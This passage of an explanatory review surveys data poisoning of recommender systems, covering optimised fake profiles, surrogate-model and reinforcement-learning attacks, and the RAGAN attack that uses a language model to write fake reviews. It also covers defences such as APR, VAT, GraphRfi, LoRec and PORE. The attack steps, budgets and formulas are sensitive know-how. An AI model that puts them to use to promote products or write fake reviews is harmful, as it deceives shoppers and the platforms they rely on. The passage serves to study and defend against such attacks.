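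*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) studies fans who promote a song by changing where it appears in their own playlists. The researchers measured success by amplification, which is 1 if the song's share of recommendations matches its share of the training data, and higher if the fans have disproportionate influence. Fans who controlled as little as 0.01% of the training data could make a little-known artist much more visible while barely affecting the recommender's overall performance. The researchers call these strategies non-adversarial.

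Whether this is manipulation depends partly on whether the feedback has to be sincere. The fans do like the song, but they choose its place in the playlist for its effect on the recommender. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) considers a less sincere case, in which users deliberately interact with items that appeal to a minority so that the recommender will serve that minority better. In the paper's simulation, recommendations for the minority improved significantly, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changed. A Steam protester, meanwhile, may be completely sincere and still cost a small developer a lot of sales, so sincerity is a poor guide to whether a campaign does harm.

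Whether people are deceived about who is acting is a clearer distinction. The accounts that clicked on products in the coattails attack looked like independent customers, but a group was using them to sell something. Anitta's fans were real people acting for themselves, and anyone could find out what they were doing. It seems wrong to class them with fraudsters, even though both groups set out to change what strangers see.

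But an open campaign can still be unfair to others. A recommendation list has limited places, so if organised fans win a place for their favourite, an artist without such fans may lose it. The listener who gets the recommendation probably doesn't know about the campaign. A platform could reasonably limit how much any small group can influence other people's lists without accusing its members of fraud. That limit would also make it harder for users to help a neglected minority in the way Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata describe.

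An automatic detector could easily mistake a well-organised fan club for fraudsters, as with the 2008 protest against *Spore*. To tell the two apart, an operator would need evidence from outside the click log, such as a record of payments or a public post asking fans to take part.

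## Fake profiles computed by optimisation, 2016 to 2025

Fans who rearrange their playlists have to guess what will influence a recommender, and so did the researchers who designed fake profiles by hand in the early 2000s. From 2016, researchers used optimisation to compute the profiles instead. The attacker trains a private copy of the recommender, adds fake profiles to its data, checks how far the target item has risen, and keeps changing the profiles until the item stops rising.

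### The two-level problem

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, set out this problem for matrix factorisation. In simplified notation, the attacker looks for the fake profiles F that maximise

A(θ(F)), where θ(F) is the θ that minimises L(θ, D) + L(θ, F)

D is the feedback from real users. θ is all the numbers inside the model, which in matrix factorisation are the short lists for users and products. L measures how badly a model fits a set of feedback, so θ(F) is the model the shop gets after training on real and fake feedback together. A measures how well that model serves the attacker's goal. For A, Li and colleagues used the sum of the target's predicted ratings over all real users, and later attacks used the target's top-N exposure.

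The budget limits the attacker's choice of F. If the shop has m real users, the attacker can add at most α × m fake accounts, where α is a share such as 1%. Each fake account can rate at most B products, and each rating must be within the shop's scale.

The problem has two levels because the attacker's optimisation contains the shop's own optimisation, which is the training of its model. Whenever the attacker changes F, training produces a different model, and A depends on that model.

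A recommender with only one number per product shows how this works. Suppose training sets the kettle's score v to minimise the sum of (r − v)² over its ratings r, plus a penalty of v² that keeps scores low for products with few ratings. Then v is the sum of the ratings divided by one more than the number of ratings. Ten real ratings of 2 give a score of 20/11 ≈ 1.82. If the seller adds five fake ratings of 5, the score rises to 45/16 ≈ 2.81.

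| Kettle's real ratings | Score before | Score after five fake 5s | Fake 5s needed for a score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ratings of 2 | 1.82 | 2.81 | 24 |
| 100 ratings of 2 | 1.98 | 2.12 | 204 |

The seller doesn't need a computer to see that five stars is the best fake rating. The difficult choice, which the example leaves out, is what else each fake account should rate. In matrix factorisation, those other ratings determine the fake account's list of numbers, which determines whose recommendations the fake five stars will affect.

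### Why the gradient is costly

Attackers can't try every combination of fake profiles. On MovieLens 100K, if nine fake accounts can each like or ignore each of 1,682 films, there are 2^15,138 combinations, a number with more than 4,500 digits. Attackers therefore start with rough profiles and improve them in small steps. For each step they need the gradient, which is how much A would change if they changed each fake rating slightly.

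The gradient is a product of two parts. One is how A changes when the model's numbers change, which is easy to calculate. The other is how the trained model changes when a fake rating changes, which takes a lot of computation because the model comes from a whole training run. An attacker with nine profiles of 50 films each could change one rating at a time and retrain after each change, but this would take 450 training runs for one small improvement.

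Li and colleagues found a shortcut. When training has finished, no small change to the model can reduce its error, and this must still hold after a fake rating changes. They used that condition to work out how the model has to move. For a product's list of numbers, the change per extra star from a fake account is approximately

(λI + Σ u uᵀ)⁻¹ ũ

Here ũ is the fake account's list, u is the list of one of the product's raters, and the sum runs over all of those raters, real and fake. λ is the strength of the training penalty, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. In the one-number example, every u is 1 and λ is 1, so the formula gives 1/(number of raters + 1). With ten real and five fake ratings, the result is 1/16 of a star.

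The attacker still has to retrain the copy after each round of changes. Li and colleagues tested one attack on a MovieLens dataset with 20 million ratings. A second attack, against a different method of filling in missing ratings, took so much computation that they tested it on only 1,000 users and 1,700 films. Both attacks raised the target's average rating more than random profiles did.

The plain gradient method picked filler items at random, and a simple statistical test could distinguish these choices from those of real users. A second version therefore also rewarded fake profiles for resembling real ones. The test could no longer distinguish the two groups, and the attack was only slightly less effective.

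Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, argued that earlier attacks had computed the gradient wrongly. They wrote that these attacks entirely ignored the part that takes the most computation, which is how the trained model depends on the fake data. This seems too harsh on Li and colleagues, who did calculate how products' numbers respond to a fake rating. But they assumed that real users' numbers stay fixed, when these also change during training.

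An exact calculation has to trace the effect of each fake rating through every step of training. Tang and colleagues showed how to do this and proposed two approximations that need less computation. They found that the exact calculation could make an attack much more harmful, so tests with the earlier methods had made recommenders look safer than they were.

They also pointed out that earlier studies had tested each attack only on the model it was designed for. Their tests on records of venue check-ins showed that an attack doesn't always work against other models, so a real attacker would have to choose the private copy with this in mind.

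### Aiming at the recommendation list

*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) optimises fake profiles to put a target product on as many users' recommendation lists as possible, since raising its predicted rating doesn't necessarily put it on any. A product is either on a list or not, so the number of lists can't directly guide small changes to the profiles. The paper replaces that number with a smooth penalty that shrinks as the target's predicted rating approaches and then passes those of the products already on the list.

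Fang and colleagues also optimised the fake profiles for only the 400 real users whose ratings most affected the predictions for the target. They found these users with an influence function, which estimates, without retraining the model, how much a prediction would change if one rating were missing from the training data. The table shows the share of real users who had the target among their first ten recommendations.

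| Attack | Amazon Digital Music, 0.5% fake accounts | Amazon Digital Music, 3% | Yelp, 0.5% | Yelp, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Li and colleagues' second version | 10.2% | 35.9% | 17.6% | 51.3% |
| New attack, optimised for all users | 13.6% | 40.2% | 23.0% | 53.2% |
| New attack, 400 random users | 9.4% | 35.1% | 16.5% | 49.2% |
| New attack, 400 influential users | 15.2% | 41.7% | 22.6% | 54.3% |

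On Yelp, fake accounts equal to 0.5% of users meant about 58 accounts, each rating the target and 20 other businesses. They put the target on the recommendation lists of about 2,600 people, 150 times as many as without an attack. Most of the improvement over the earlier method came from optimising for a place on those lists. Optimising for influential users worked much better than optimising for 400 random users, but only slightly better than optimising for everyone. At 0.5% on Yelp, it was slightly worse than optimising for everyone.

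Fang and colleagues used the optimisation only to choose the filler items. They discarded the computed scores and gave each item a random score around its average, as in the hand-designed average attack, to make the accounts look more normal. The advantage over older attacks therefore came from the choice of which items to rate.

These results are for an attacker who knows the algorithm, its settings and every rating. In further tests, the attacker saw only the ratings closest to the target in the network of users and products, and didn't know how many numbers the model used to represent each user. The attack still worked, and got stronger as the attacker saw more ratings.

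### Deep recommenders

By 2020 many companies were replacing matrix factorisation with neural networks. Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, were the first to study systematically how to poison recommenders that use neural networks. Their attack outperformed existing ones on three real datasets, even when the recommender had a detector for fake users.

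A later comparison in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* suggests how much it helps to design an attack for neural networks. On a dataset of musical instruments, Huang and colleagues' attack gained more exposure than Li and colleagues' gradient method, by 12% against matrix factorisation, 55% against a neural network and 69% against LightGCN, a recommender that passes information along the links between users and products. Huang and colleagues' attacker here knew the recommender's type and all of its data. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (2024), a survey, cites other attacks designed for particular types of recommender, including those that use knowledge graphs.

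### Attacks without access to the model

PoisonRec, published by Song and colleagues in 2020, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The attack doesn't need a gradient or any knowledge of the recommender's algorithm. The program generates fake profiles, observes how often the recommender then shows the target product, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that worked. To pick products from a large catalogue, it follows a binary tree, which can reduce a choice among 100,000 products to about 17 two-way choices.

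The program has to see the result of each trial, but Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reverse Attack* that an attacker rarely knows how often a site recommended an item over a given period. If a shop retrains its model every night, a thousand trials would also take almost three years, and the data would contain the fake profiles from every earlier trial.

Zhang and colleagues instead built a surrogate model, a stand-in for the hidden recommender, using only what any visitor can see. Their program opened a product page, recorded its list of similar products, then moved to one of those and repeated the process. On MovieLens, which bases recommendations on a user's own ratings, they rated films and recorded what the site then suggested. They trained the surrogate to give each product a position, with products the site recommended together placed close to each other. The table shows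 how many of each site's recommendations the surrogate reproduced.

| Site | Items collected | Share of the site's items | Match, top 5 | Match, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, Manhattan | 5,000 | 25% | 97% | 96% |
| Airbnb, United States | 50,000 | 7.6% | 83% | 66% |
| Amazon, all products | 50,000 | 0.014% | 75% | 50% |

When Zhang and colleagues collected 50,000 items from Amazon's book section alone, the top-20 match rose to 75%. A seller who cares only about kettles could similarly copy just a shop's kettle section. But the researchers tested the surrogate on items from the same collections they had trained it on, so the match may be worse for other items.

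For ethical reasons, they attacked only recommenders that they ran themselves on existing datasets. Against an item-to-item system, fake accounts equal to 0.1% of users put the target items in 4% to 6% of the places on top-ten lists, compared with less than 2% for a random attack. With 5% fake accounts, the targets took 38% to 46% of the places. Against matrix factorisation, the attack did slightly worse than Li and colleagues' methods, which used full knowledge of the system. An attacker who knows neither the data nor the algorithm can therefore be almost as effective as one who knows both, at least on datasets of this size.

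### Promoting a product through an easier one

Some products are hard to promote because they are unlike what the intended customers like. *IndirectAD* (2025) first looks for a "trigger item", another product that is easier to promote to those customers. The fake accounts then interact with both products, so the recommender learns to associate them. If the seller wants keen bakers to see the kettle, the trigger item might be a popular mixing bowl. The Taobao sellers who clicked on best-sellers together with a poor product used much the same idea, but *IndirectAD* computes which trigger item to use.

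The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate model on part of the data.
2. For each possible trigger, the attacker takes one optimisation step towards promoting it and measures how much the attack's loss falls. The product with the largest fall becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker creates fake profiles with random interactions, and adds the trigger and the target to each of them.
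4. The attacker improves the profiles step by step to minimise α × (loss for the target) + (1 − α) × (loss for the trigger). Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, not the budget share in Li and colleagues' problem.

The fourth step takes 50 rounds, and in each round the attacker trains the surrogate for 100 passes through the data. The weight α makes little difference; in one test, exposure stayed between 0.95% and 1.05% as α went from 0.1 to 0.9. The choice of trigger matters more. When the attacked recommender used matrix factorisation, a trigger that was simply more popular with the intended customers than with everyone else gave less than half the exposure of the computed trigger.

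The researchers computed the profiles from half of the users in each of four public datasets, then trained the recommender under attack on all the users. The baseline was Tang and colleagues' attack. The table gives the share of the intended customers who saw the target among their first 20 recommendations from a matrix factorisation model. The budget was 0.1% of the half that the attacker could see, or about 0.05% of all users.

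| Dataset | Real users | Fake accounts | No attack | Tang and colleagues | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Books | 21,965 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
| Amazon Arts | 19,008 | 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Steam games | 31,971 | 15 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 3 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |

The attack also worked on two neural recommenders that differed from the surrogate. On Amazon Books, exposure was 0.76% for both. With half the budget (five accounts), exposure on Books was 0.38% for matrix factorisation, and the baseline again achieved nothing.

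These gains are small in absolute terms. All the main Books percentages are multiples of 0.0952%, which corresponds to one person in a group of about 1,050. An exposure of 1.14% would then be 12 people, or about one for each fake account. On Steam, 15 accounts seem to have reached about seven people. A seller who paid for those accounts would probably lose money unless the first viewers started a feedback loop, and the experiment didn't measure whether that happens.

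Some of the differences may also be due to chance. On MovieLens 1M, exposure rose from 5.82% to 6.20% with a single fake account, but the two runs without an attack differed by more than that, at 5.36% and 5.82%.

The baseline, Tang and colleagues' attack, also did much better in another set of experiments on Books, which appear to use the same settings as an earlier test with randomly chosen customers. In the earlier test, the baseline had no effect with ten accounts, and IndirectAD achieved 0.40%. In the later one, the baseline reached 0.31% and IndirectAD 0.74%. With five accounts, the results were 0.15% and 0.19%, a difference within the variation between runs. An indirect attack seems to help with ten accounts, but the evidence that it helps with five is weak.

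### Fake profiles with written reviews

RAGAN, the attack in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, uses a language model to write a matching review for every rating, whereas the fake accounts described so far only rate or click. Some recommenders learn from review text as well as scores, and a plausible review may also persuade people who read it.

RAGAN starts from real profiles, preferably of active users who like products similar to the target. A neural network learns their rating patterns and produces similar fake ratings, and each fake profile gives the target the highest score. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes each review using the product's picture and description, along with three real reviews that have the same star rating and come from the same or similar-looking products. It is also instructed to write from a particular point of view,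 such as that of someone who cares about price.

Two more neural networks evaluate the result: a surrogate recommender that uses reviews, and a detector trained to distinguish fake profiles from real ones. RAGAN retrains both while adjusting the fake ratings to gain exposure in the surrogate's recommendations and evade the detector.

The researchers tested RAGAN on Amazon reviews of musical instruments and car products and on Yelp reviews of businesses, and compared it with ten other attacks. The strongest of these was R-Trojan, their own earlier attack, which wrote its reviews with GPT-2, a much older language model. Fake accounts made up 3% of users, and each rated as many products as the average real user, about seven on Amazon and 19 on Yelp. The table shows the share of real users who saw the target in their top ten recommendations.

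| Dataset and recommender | Random attack | Li and colleagues' gradient method | R-Trojan | RAGAN | RAGAN with half the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments, matrix factorisation | 26.5% | 39.0% | 55.3% | 63.1% | 57.8% |
| Instruments, neural network | 15.0% | 16.3% | 33.8% | 42.1% | 39.0% |
| Instruments, LightGCN | 6.0% | 8.9% | 18.6% | 25.7% | 22.0% |
| Yelp, matrix factorisation | 9.4% | 10.8% | 18.5% | 24.9% | 23.8% |
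| Yelp, neural network | 7.8% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 20.4% | 18.7% |
| Yelp, LightGCN | 1.4% | 2.5% | 9.3% | 13.1% | 11.6% |

On car products, RAGAN scored between 21% and 32%, again ahead of every other attack. The paper presents RAGAN as practical for an attacker with limited knowledge, but its main results are for an attacker who has all of the shop's data. With only half of the data, RAGAN loses up to about a seventh of its exposure, so it would still beat R-Trojan in all six rows of the table.

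None of the three recommenders in the table uses reviews, but exposure on instruments with matrix factorisation still fell from 63.1% to 55.8% when the researchers removed the example reviews. The reviews can only have affected this result through the surrogate, whose feedback shaped the fake ratings.

The text made a larger difference against DeepCoNN, a recommender that takes it as input. On the instruments data, about seven fake accounts, equal to 0.5% of users, put the target in the top ten for 33% of users. R-Trojan reached 12% with the same number of accounts. This suggests that better writing is especially useful when the attacker has few accounts.

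The evidence that the profiles would escape notice is weaker. The reviews scored as more natural than R-Trojan's on an automatic measure of how predictable the text is. The researchers also mapped the profiles and found fake ones scattered among real ones, but the map used features from RAGAN's own detector. The attack had trained against that detector, so the overlap doesn't show that a different detector would miss the fakes.

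### Recommenders trained on users' devices

A federated recommender learns on people's phones or computers, which send the company proposed changes to the model instead of the users' ratings. This protects privacy, but a malicious device can send any numbers, whereas a fake rating cannot exceed five stars. *Spattack* (Yan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used this freedom to promote items to a chosen group of users, defined by what they had already watched or played. On MovieLens 1M, malicious accounts equal to 0.1% of users, or about six, put the promoted items in the top five for everyone in the group but for only 3.8% of other users.

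### How many accounts an attack needs

*IndirectAD* argues that companies have underestimated poisoning because earlier attacks needed fake accounts equal to at least 1% of users. On a site with a million users, that would be 10,000 accounts, compared with 500 for an attack that needs 0.05%. But Fang and colleagues' earlier attack reached 6.4% of Yelp users with about 35 fake accounts, or 0.3% of users, although the attackers had full knowledge of the system. Lam and Riedl's 25 fake users in 2004 were also only a third of one percent.

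Measuring fake accounts as a share of all users may be a mistake. Li and colleagues' formula for how a fake rating moves a product sums over the people who rated that product and doesn't include the site's total number of users. Five fake ratings raise the kettle's score from 1.82 to 2.81 whether the shop has a thousand customers or 300 million. In the larger shop, those five accounts are less than 0.000002% of users.

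However, a larger shop usually has more products competing for the same ten places. The seller in the one-number example needs 24 fake ratings if rival kettles score 4.0 and 59 if they score 4.5. Fake accounts that resemble only bakers also do little to reach other customers. The number of accounts needed depends on how many ratings the target has, how strong its rivals are and how many kinds of customer the seller wants to reach. None of these has to grow in proportion to the number of users, so results from a small dataset don't give a fixed percentage of fake accounts needed elsewhere.

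Using more accounts also costs more. At a dollar each, 500 accounts cost $500 and 10,000 cost $10,000. Tang and colleagues cite a report that each extra star in a product's rating brings its seller 5% to 9% more revenue. For a kettle with $100,000 in annual sales, an extra star would add at most $9,000 in revenue a year, and less in profit, which could pay for 500 accounts within the year but not 10,000.

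These figures leave out the cost of buying products. If a shop counts only ratings from people who bought the product, the 43 fake accounts in RAGAN's instruments experiment would have to make about 300 purchases. Smaller attacks may also lose more of their effect to detection. When Fang and colleagues deleted the accounts that a standard detector flagged, their 0.5% attack on Yelp lost about four-fifths of its exposure, while the 3% attack lost about a quarter.

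### Visible data, small datasets and retraining

Attackers can see a shop's public ratings and reviews, but clicks and purchases are mostly hidden, and a company can restrict or alter what outsiders collect. In tests where the attacker sees half of the data, attacks become moderately less effective, but that half comes from the same site and often the same product category. *IndirectAD* warns that an attack might carry over less well if it relied on data from an unrelated site, but didn't test this.

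The public datasets are also far smaller than a working shop's. RAGAN's instruments dataset has 1,429 users and 900 products, so a product in the top ten ranks above 99% of the catalogue. Amazon has more than 350 million products, according to Zhang and colleagues. A working recommender usually narrows down the catalogue in several stages before ranking, and a product that fails an early stage never reaches the model under attack.

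Computing time is less of an obstacle if the attacker tests only popular items as triggers. IndirectAD took about three and a half hours to test all 20,679 books as possible triggers. Testing only the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and kept 95% of the exposure.

Finally, the experiments train the recommender immediately after the attacker adds the fake profiles. A real shop might retrain in an hour or a month, and its customers keep rating products in the meantime. To allow for newer data, *IndirectAD* trained the recommender on twice as many users as the attacker had seen, but it divided the data by user, not by date, so the test doesn't show what happens when tastes change or a best-seller goes out of fashion.

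A delay before retraining can help the shop in two ways. The shop can find and delete fake accounts before the model learns from them, and new honest ratings can dilute the fake ones. If the kettle collects 90 more ratings of 2 before the next training run, the seller's five fake ratings will raise its score by 0.14 instead of 0.99. But this dilution only happens if people already see and buy the kettle. Otherwise, it gathers no honest ratings and the fake ones keep their full effect.

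## Recommenders trained to withstand poisoned feedback, 2018 to 2026

Recommenders are sometimes trained on fake ratings that filters have missed. Wang and colleagues distinguish defences that filter the data from defences that make training more robust. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) argues that filters inevitably remove some normal data when they try to catch most of the fakes. Robust training keeps the data but tries to limit the harm from the fakes. Since 2018, researchers have tried adding noise to the model during training, training a detector together with the recommender, and combining the votes of many recommenders.

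### Adding worst-case noise

The idea of adding noise came from image recognition, where a tiny, carefully chosen change to a picture can make a program misclassify it. Training on such altered pictures makes the program more reliable. He, He and colleagues (2018) adapted this method to recommenders in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*. A recommender's inputs are mostly ID numbers, and a slightly different ID means a different customer, so they added the noise to the numbers inside the model.

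Their method, APR, starts from a standard way of training on clicks and purchases. The program picks a user, a product the user chose and a product the user didn't choose, then adjusts the model so that the chosen product scores higher. APR requires this to remain true when noise disturbs the model. It minimises

L(θ) + λ × L(θ + Δ)

As before, θ is all the numbers inside the model. L measures how often and how badly the model ranks products in the wrong order, and λ sets the importance of the second term. Δ is the most damaging noise up to a chosen size, ε.

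Suppose a matrix factorisation model represents Alice by the list (1.2, 0.5), a toaster she bought by (1, 0) and a kettle she ignored by (0, 1). The toaster scores 1.2 and the kettle 0.5. Noise of size 0.6 in the worst direction changes Alice's list to about (0.78, 0.92), which puts the kettle ahead. Noise of the same size in another direction changes her original list to about (1.62, 0.92), which leaves the gap at 0.7. Adversarial personalised ranking (APR) would train the model until the toaster stayed ahead in both cases.

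On Gowalla, a dataset of places where people checked in, random noise of size 0.4 reduced the quality of a normally trained model's recommendations by 1.6%, while worst-case noise of the same size reduced it by 21.2%. He et al. took this as a sign that the model had learned accidental details of its training data. APR improved accuracy by 11.2% on average over three datasets, so its main drawback is the extra computation, since every training step needs one calculation to find the noise and another to update the model.

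### Why resistance to noise may not stop fake users

Xiangnan He and colleagues developed adversarial personalized ranking (APR) to improve ordinary recommendations, and others later used it as a defence against fake accounts. APR keeps recommendations stable when the trained model's parameters change slightly. But fake profiles in the log change the parameters that training produces, and APR doesn't keep these close to what a log without them would have produced.

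APR may even protect the attack, because it doesn't distinguish fake choices in the log from real ones and so trains the recommender to preserve both under noise. If a hundred fake accounts choose the kettle over everything else, APR makes that preference harder to disturb.

Fake ratings can also move a product much further than APR's noise does. In the one-number recommender from earlier, five fake ratings raised the kettle's score by almost one star. APR could use noise that large, but it would add the noise to every product, including those nobody had attacked. APR also trains against the noise that most harms rankings in general, while a seller who promotes one kettle hardly affects overall accuracy.

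### More noise for some users

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, found that a given attack affects only a minority of users. At ten points during training, they recorded which users had a promoted item among their first 50 recommendations. Most users never had one, and almost none had one at all ten points. The affected users tended to be those whose choices the model fitted best. A model that closely fits a user's history also learns the false links that fake accounts create between that history and the promoted item.

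Their method, vulnerability-aware training (VAT), therefore applies more noise to users whom the model fits well and less to others. It updates these amounts during training because the fit keeps changing.

They tested VAT with fake accounts equal to 1% of users and five target items that nobody had been recommended before the attack. The table shows the percentage of real users whose top 50 recommendations then included a given target, averaged over the five targets.

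| Attack | Gowalla, matrix factorisation: no defence | APR | VAT | Yelp, LightGCN: no defence | APR | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.148 | 0.201 | 0.121 | 0.381 | 0.291 | 0.082 |
| Bandwagon | 0.120 | 0.184 | 0.101 | 1.286 | 1.052 | 0.694 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.201 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.451 | 0.370 | 0.365 |
| Tang and colleagues | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.103 | 1.761 | 1.139 | 0.927 |

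On Gowalla, APR made three of the four attacks more successful. SharpCF, a later variant that *Robust Recommender System* (2023) describes as needing less computation, made all four more successful. VAT reduced exposure in all eight cases, although some of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. For example, exposure under the bandwagon attack on Gowalla fell from 0.120 ± 0.027 to 0.101 ± 0.038.

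The attacks were also weak to begin with. On Gowalla, about 300 fake accounts using Huang and colleagues' attack put each target on only about 60 people's lists, and VAT reduced that to about eight. The attackers didn't know the recommender's design or parameters. In the more powerful attacks described earlier, attackers knew far more and reached thousands of people with fewer accounts.

VAT did not measurably reduce accuracy. The hit ratio measures how many of the places people really visited appear in their first 20 recommendations. On clean Gowalla data, it was 11.4% for the ordinary model, 13.1% for APR and 13.4% for VAT. An operator could therefore use VAT for its accuracy alone, whatever protection it provides.

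### Training the recommender with a detector

The early detectors removed suspicious profiles before training. Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2020), in *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection*, instead trained the detector and the recommender together. Their system, GraphRfi, gives each user a weight equal to the estimated probability that the user is genuine. It minimises

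average of [weight × (predicted rating − actual rating)²] + μ × (detector's error)

where μ balances the two tasks. The detector uses facts about each account, such as how many products it has rated and whether its first and last reviews have the same date. It also uses the recommender's average error for that account, because the researchers expected genuine people to be more predictable than fraudsters.

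In the one-number recommender, the kettle's weighted score is the weighted sum of its ratings divided by one more than the sum of the weights. Suppose ten honest customers with a weight of 0.95 each give it two stars, and five fakes with a weight of 0.1 each give it five. The score is (19 + 2.5) / (9.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.95, compared with 2.81 when every rating has a weight of 1. If the detector misses the fakes and gives them 0.95 too, the score is 2.80, almost the same as with no defence.

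Zhang and colleagues tested GraphRfi on Yelp reviews from 32,393 users, 30% of whom had posted reviews that Yelp's own filter marked as fake. When they trained only on genuine users, its rating error was 0.8% lower than that of ordinary matrix factorisation, so the weights didn't reduce accuracy on clean data. When they added all the fraudsters, its error was 15.5% lower. But this test measured the error over all products, so it gives little evidence of whether a seller could still promote a particular product.

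GraphRfi's detector found 99% of the fraudsters on Yelp, with 99% precision. It did nearly as well on Amazon film reviews. The Amazon results are less convincing because the researchers labelled people as fraudsters if less than 30% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful", and that share was also one of the detector's inputs.

### Using a language model to judge behaviour

A detector that learns from one type of fake account may miss another. The researchers behind VAT tried to reduce this problem with a language model, which has learned from a huge amount of text what people tend to buy and read. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *LoRec*, applied the idea to recommenders that predict a person's next choice from the order of earlier ones. LoRec works as follows:

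1. The program gives a language model from the Llama 2 family a list of the products in a user's history, and asks how likely it is that the user is a fraudster.
2. It converts the language model's output into a list of numbers.
3. It trains a smaller detector on simulated bandwagon accounts and the shop's own users, and encourages the detector's description of each user to agree with the language model's.
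4. At regular intervals, it takes a point from every user whose suspicion score is above average and shares those points equally among everyone else.
5. It converts each user's points into a weight for training the recommender.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are above average at each update. Those 200 lose one point each, and the other 800 gain a quarter of a point each. A user who is above average at one update out of five finishes with the same number of points, so one mistake does no lasting harm. A user who starts with two points and is above average all five times ends at −3, and their weight falls from 1 to about 0.05.

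However, some users will nearly always be above average, even when nobody is attacking the shop. An honest person with unusual tastes could lose influence in update after update, much as the early detectors often wrongly flagged such people as fake.

The main experiment included 61,521 Amazon customers who had reviewed games and about 615 fake accounts. The table again shows the average percentage of real users who had a target item in their top 50.

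| Attack | No defence | GraphRfi | Language-model detector alone | LoRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.889 | 0.819 | 0.303 | 0.068 |
| Bandwagon | 0.904 | 0.895 | 0.235 | 0.105 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.458 | 0.506 | 0.319 | 0.103 |
| Tang and colleagues | 0.858 | 0.950 | 0.432 | 0.080 |

LoRec's training examples of fake accounts all came from bandwagon attacks, so its success against the other three attacks is good evidence that it can detect kinds of fake account it wasn't trained on. GraphRfi was trained on the same examples, but two of the attacks were more effective against it than against a recommender with no defence. On a news dataset without an attack, LoRec's hit ratio for the first ten recommendations was 11.33%, compared with 11.29% for the ordinary recommender. LoRec needs more computation because the language model has to process every user's history.

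### Attackers who know the defence

These tests mostly used attacks that were not designed to get past the defence. *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) assumes a much stronger attacker, who has all the data and knows the recommendation algorithm. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Yan and colleagues object that access to users' complete histories is often unrealistic. Still, a defence that withstands such an attacker should also withstand a weaker one, and the reverse doesn't follow.

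MetaC, an attack by Lai and colleagues, uses optimisation to choose which products each fake account rates and what ratings it gives. It did better against GraphRfi than any other attack they tried.

GraphRfi's weakness was in the labels it learns from. The researchers assumed that the shop had correctly identified 30% of the new fake accounts and labelled the other 70% as genuine. As the detector learned to reproduce those labels, its fraud scores for the mislabelled accounts fell steadily until they were almost as low as those for honest users. GraphRfi therefore gave the mislabelled accounts nearly full weight. Deleting the 30% that the shop had identified sometimes made the problem worse, because the detector then had fewer examples of fakes to learn from.

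Lai and colleagues tried to fix this with PDR, which treats labels as uncertain. An account that the shop labels genuine starts with a 20% chance of being fake, and PDR gradually changes the label if the detector becomes confident that it's wrong. They tested PDR and a GraphRfi-style detector with matrix factorisation. The table gives the percentage of users with a target in their top ten, averaged over five targets.

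| Dataset and fake accounts | No attack | MetaC, no defence | GraphRfi-style detector | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 0.3% | 21.4 | 33.5 | 26.1 | 24.0 |
| Yelp, 1% | 21.4 | 70.1 | 33.9 | 30.9 |
| Amazon films, 0.3% | 18.3 | 35.0 | 26.4 | 19.9 |
| Amazon films, 1% | 18.3 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 53.9 |

PDR resisted small attacks well, but at an attack size of 1% on the film data it prevented only about a sixth of the extra exposure. The researchers also appear to have computed these fake profiles against plain matrix factorisation, so an attacker who designed them against PDR might do better. The Yelp percentages are high partly because that dataset has only 201 restaurants and hotels, so a top-ten list covers 5% of them.

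VAT has passed one test of this kind. Its designers adapted Huang and colleagues' attack to it and tested the result on matrix factorisation with the Gowalla data. Exposure was 0.033%, or about ten people, compared with 0.028%, or about eight, for the ordinary version. This is encouraging, but of the four attacks on that model, VAT had already handled this one best. The designers said they couldn't adapt Tang and colleagues' attack, which had left almost four times as much exposure, because it depends too closely on the model's loss function. A different method might get around that difficulty.

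The attackers in LoRec's main comparison didn't know the recommender's design. A seller who knew it could generate many possible purchase histories, ask a language model which ones looked suspicious, and use only those it didn't flag. RAGAN, the attack that generates its own reviews, already trains its fake profiles against a detector in a similar way. LoRec's results therefore apply to attackers who don't try to evade detection like this.

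### Letting many recommenders vote

Jia and colleagues built PORE to end the cycle in which every new defence leads to a new attack. PORE has certified robustness, meaning a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the output by more than a stated amount. The budget limits only the number of fake accounts. The attacker may know all the ratings and the algorithm, and each fake account may rate any number of products.

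PORE trains many recommenders, each on the ratings of a small random group of users. Each recommender votes for one product for every member of its group, and PORE recommends to each user the products that got the most votes for that user. Fake accounts can affect only the recommenders whose groups include them, so the rest vote exactly as they would have without the attack.

Suppose a shop has ten customers and trains a separate recommender on each possible group of three. Alice belongs to 36 of the 120 groups. Of her 36 recommenders, 25 vote for the toaster and 11 for the kettle. The kettle seller then adds fake accounts, which create new groups of three. In the worst case, every recommender trained on a group that includes both Alice and a fake account votes for the kettle.

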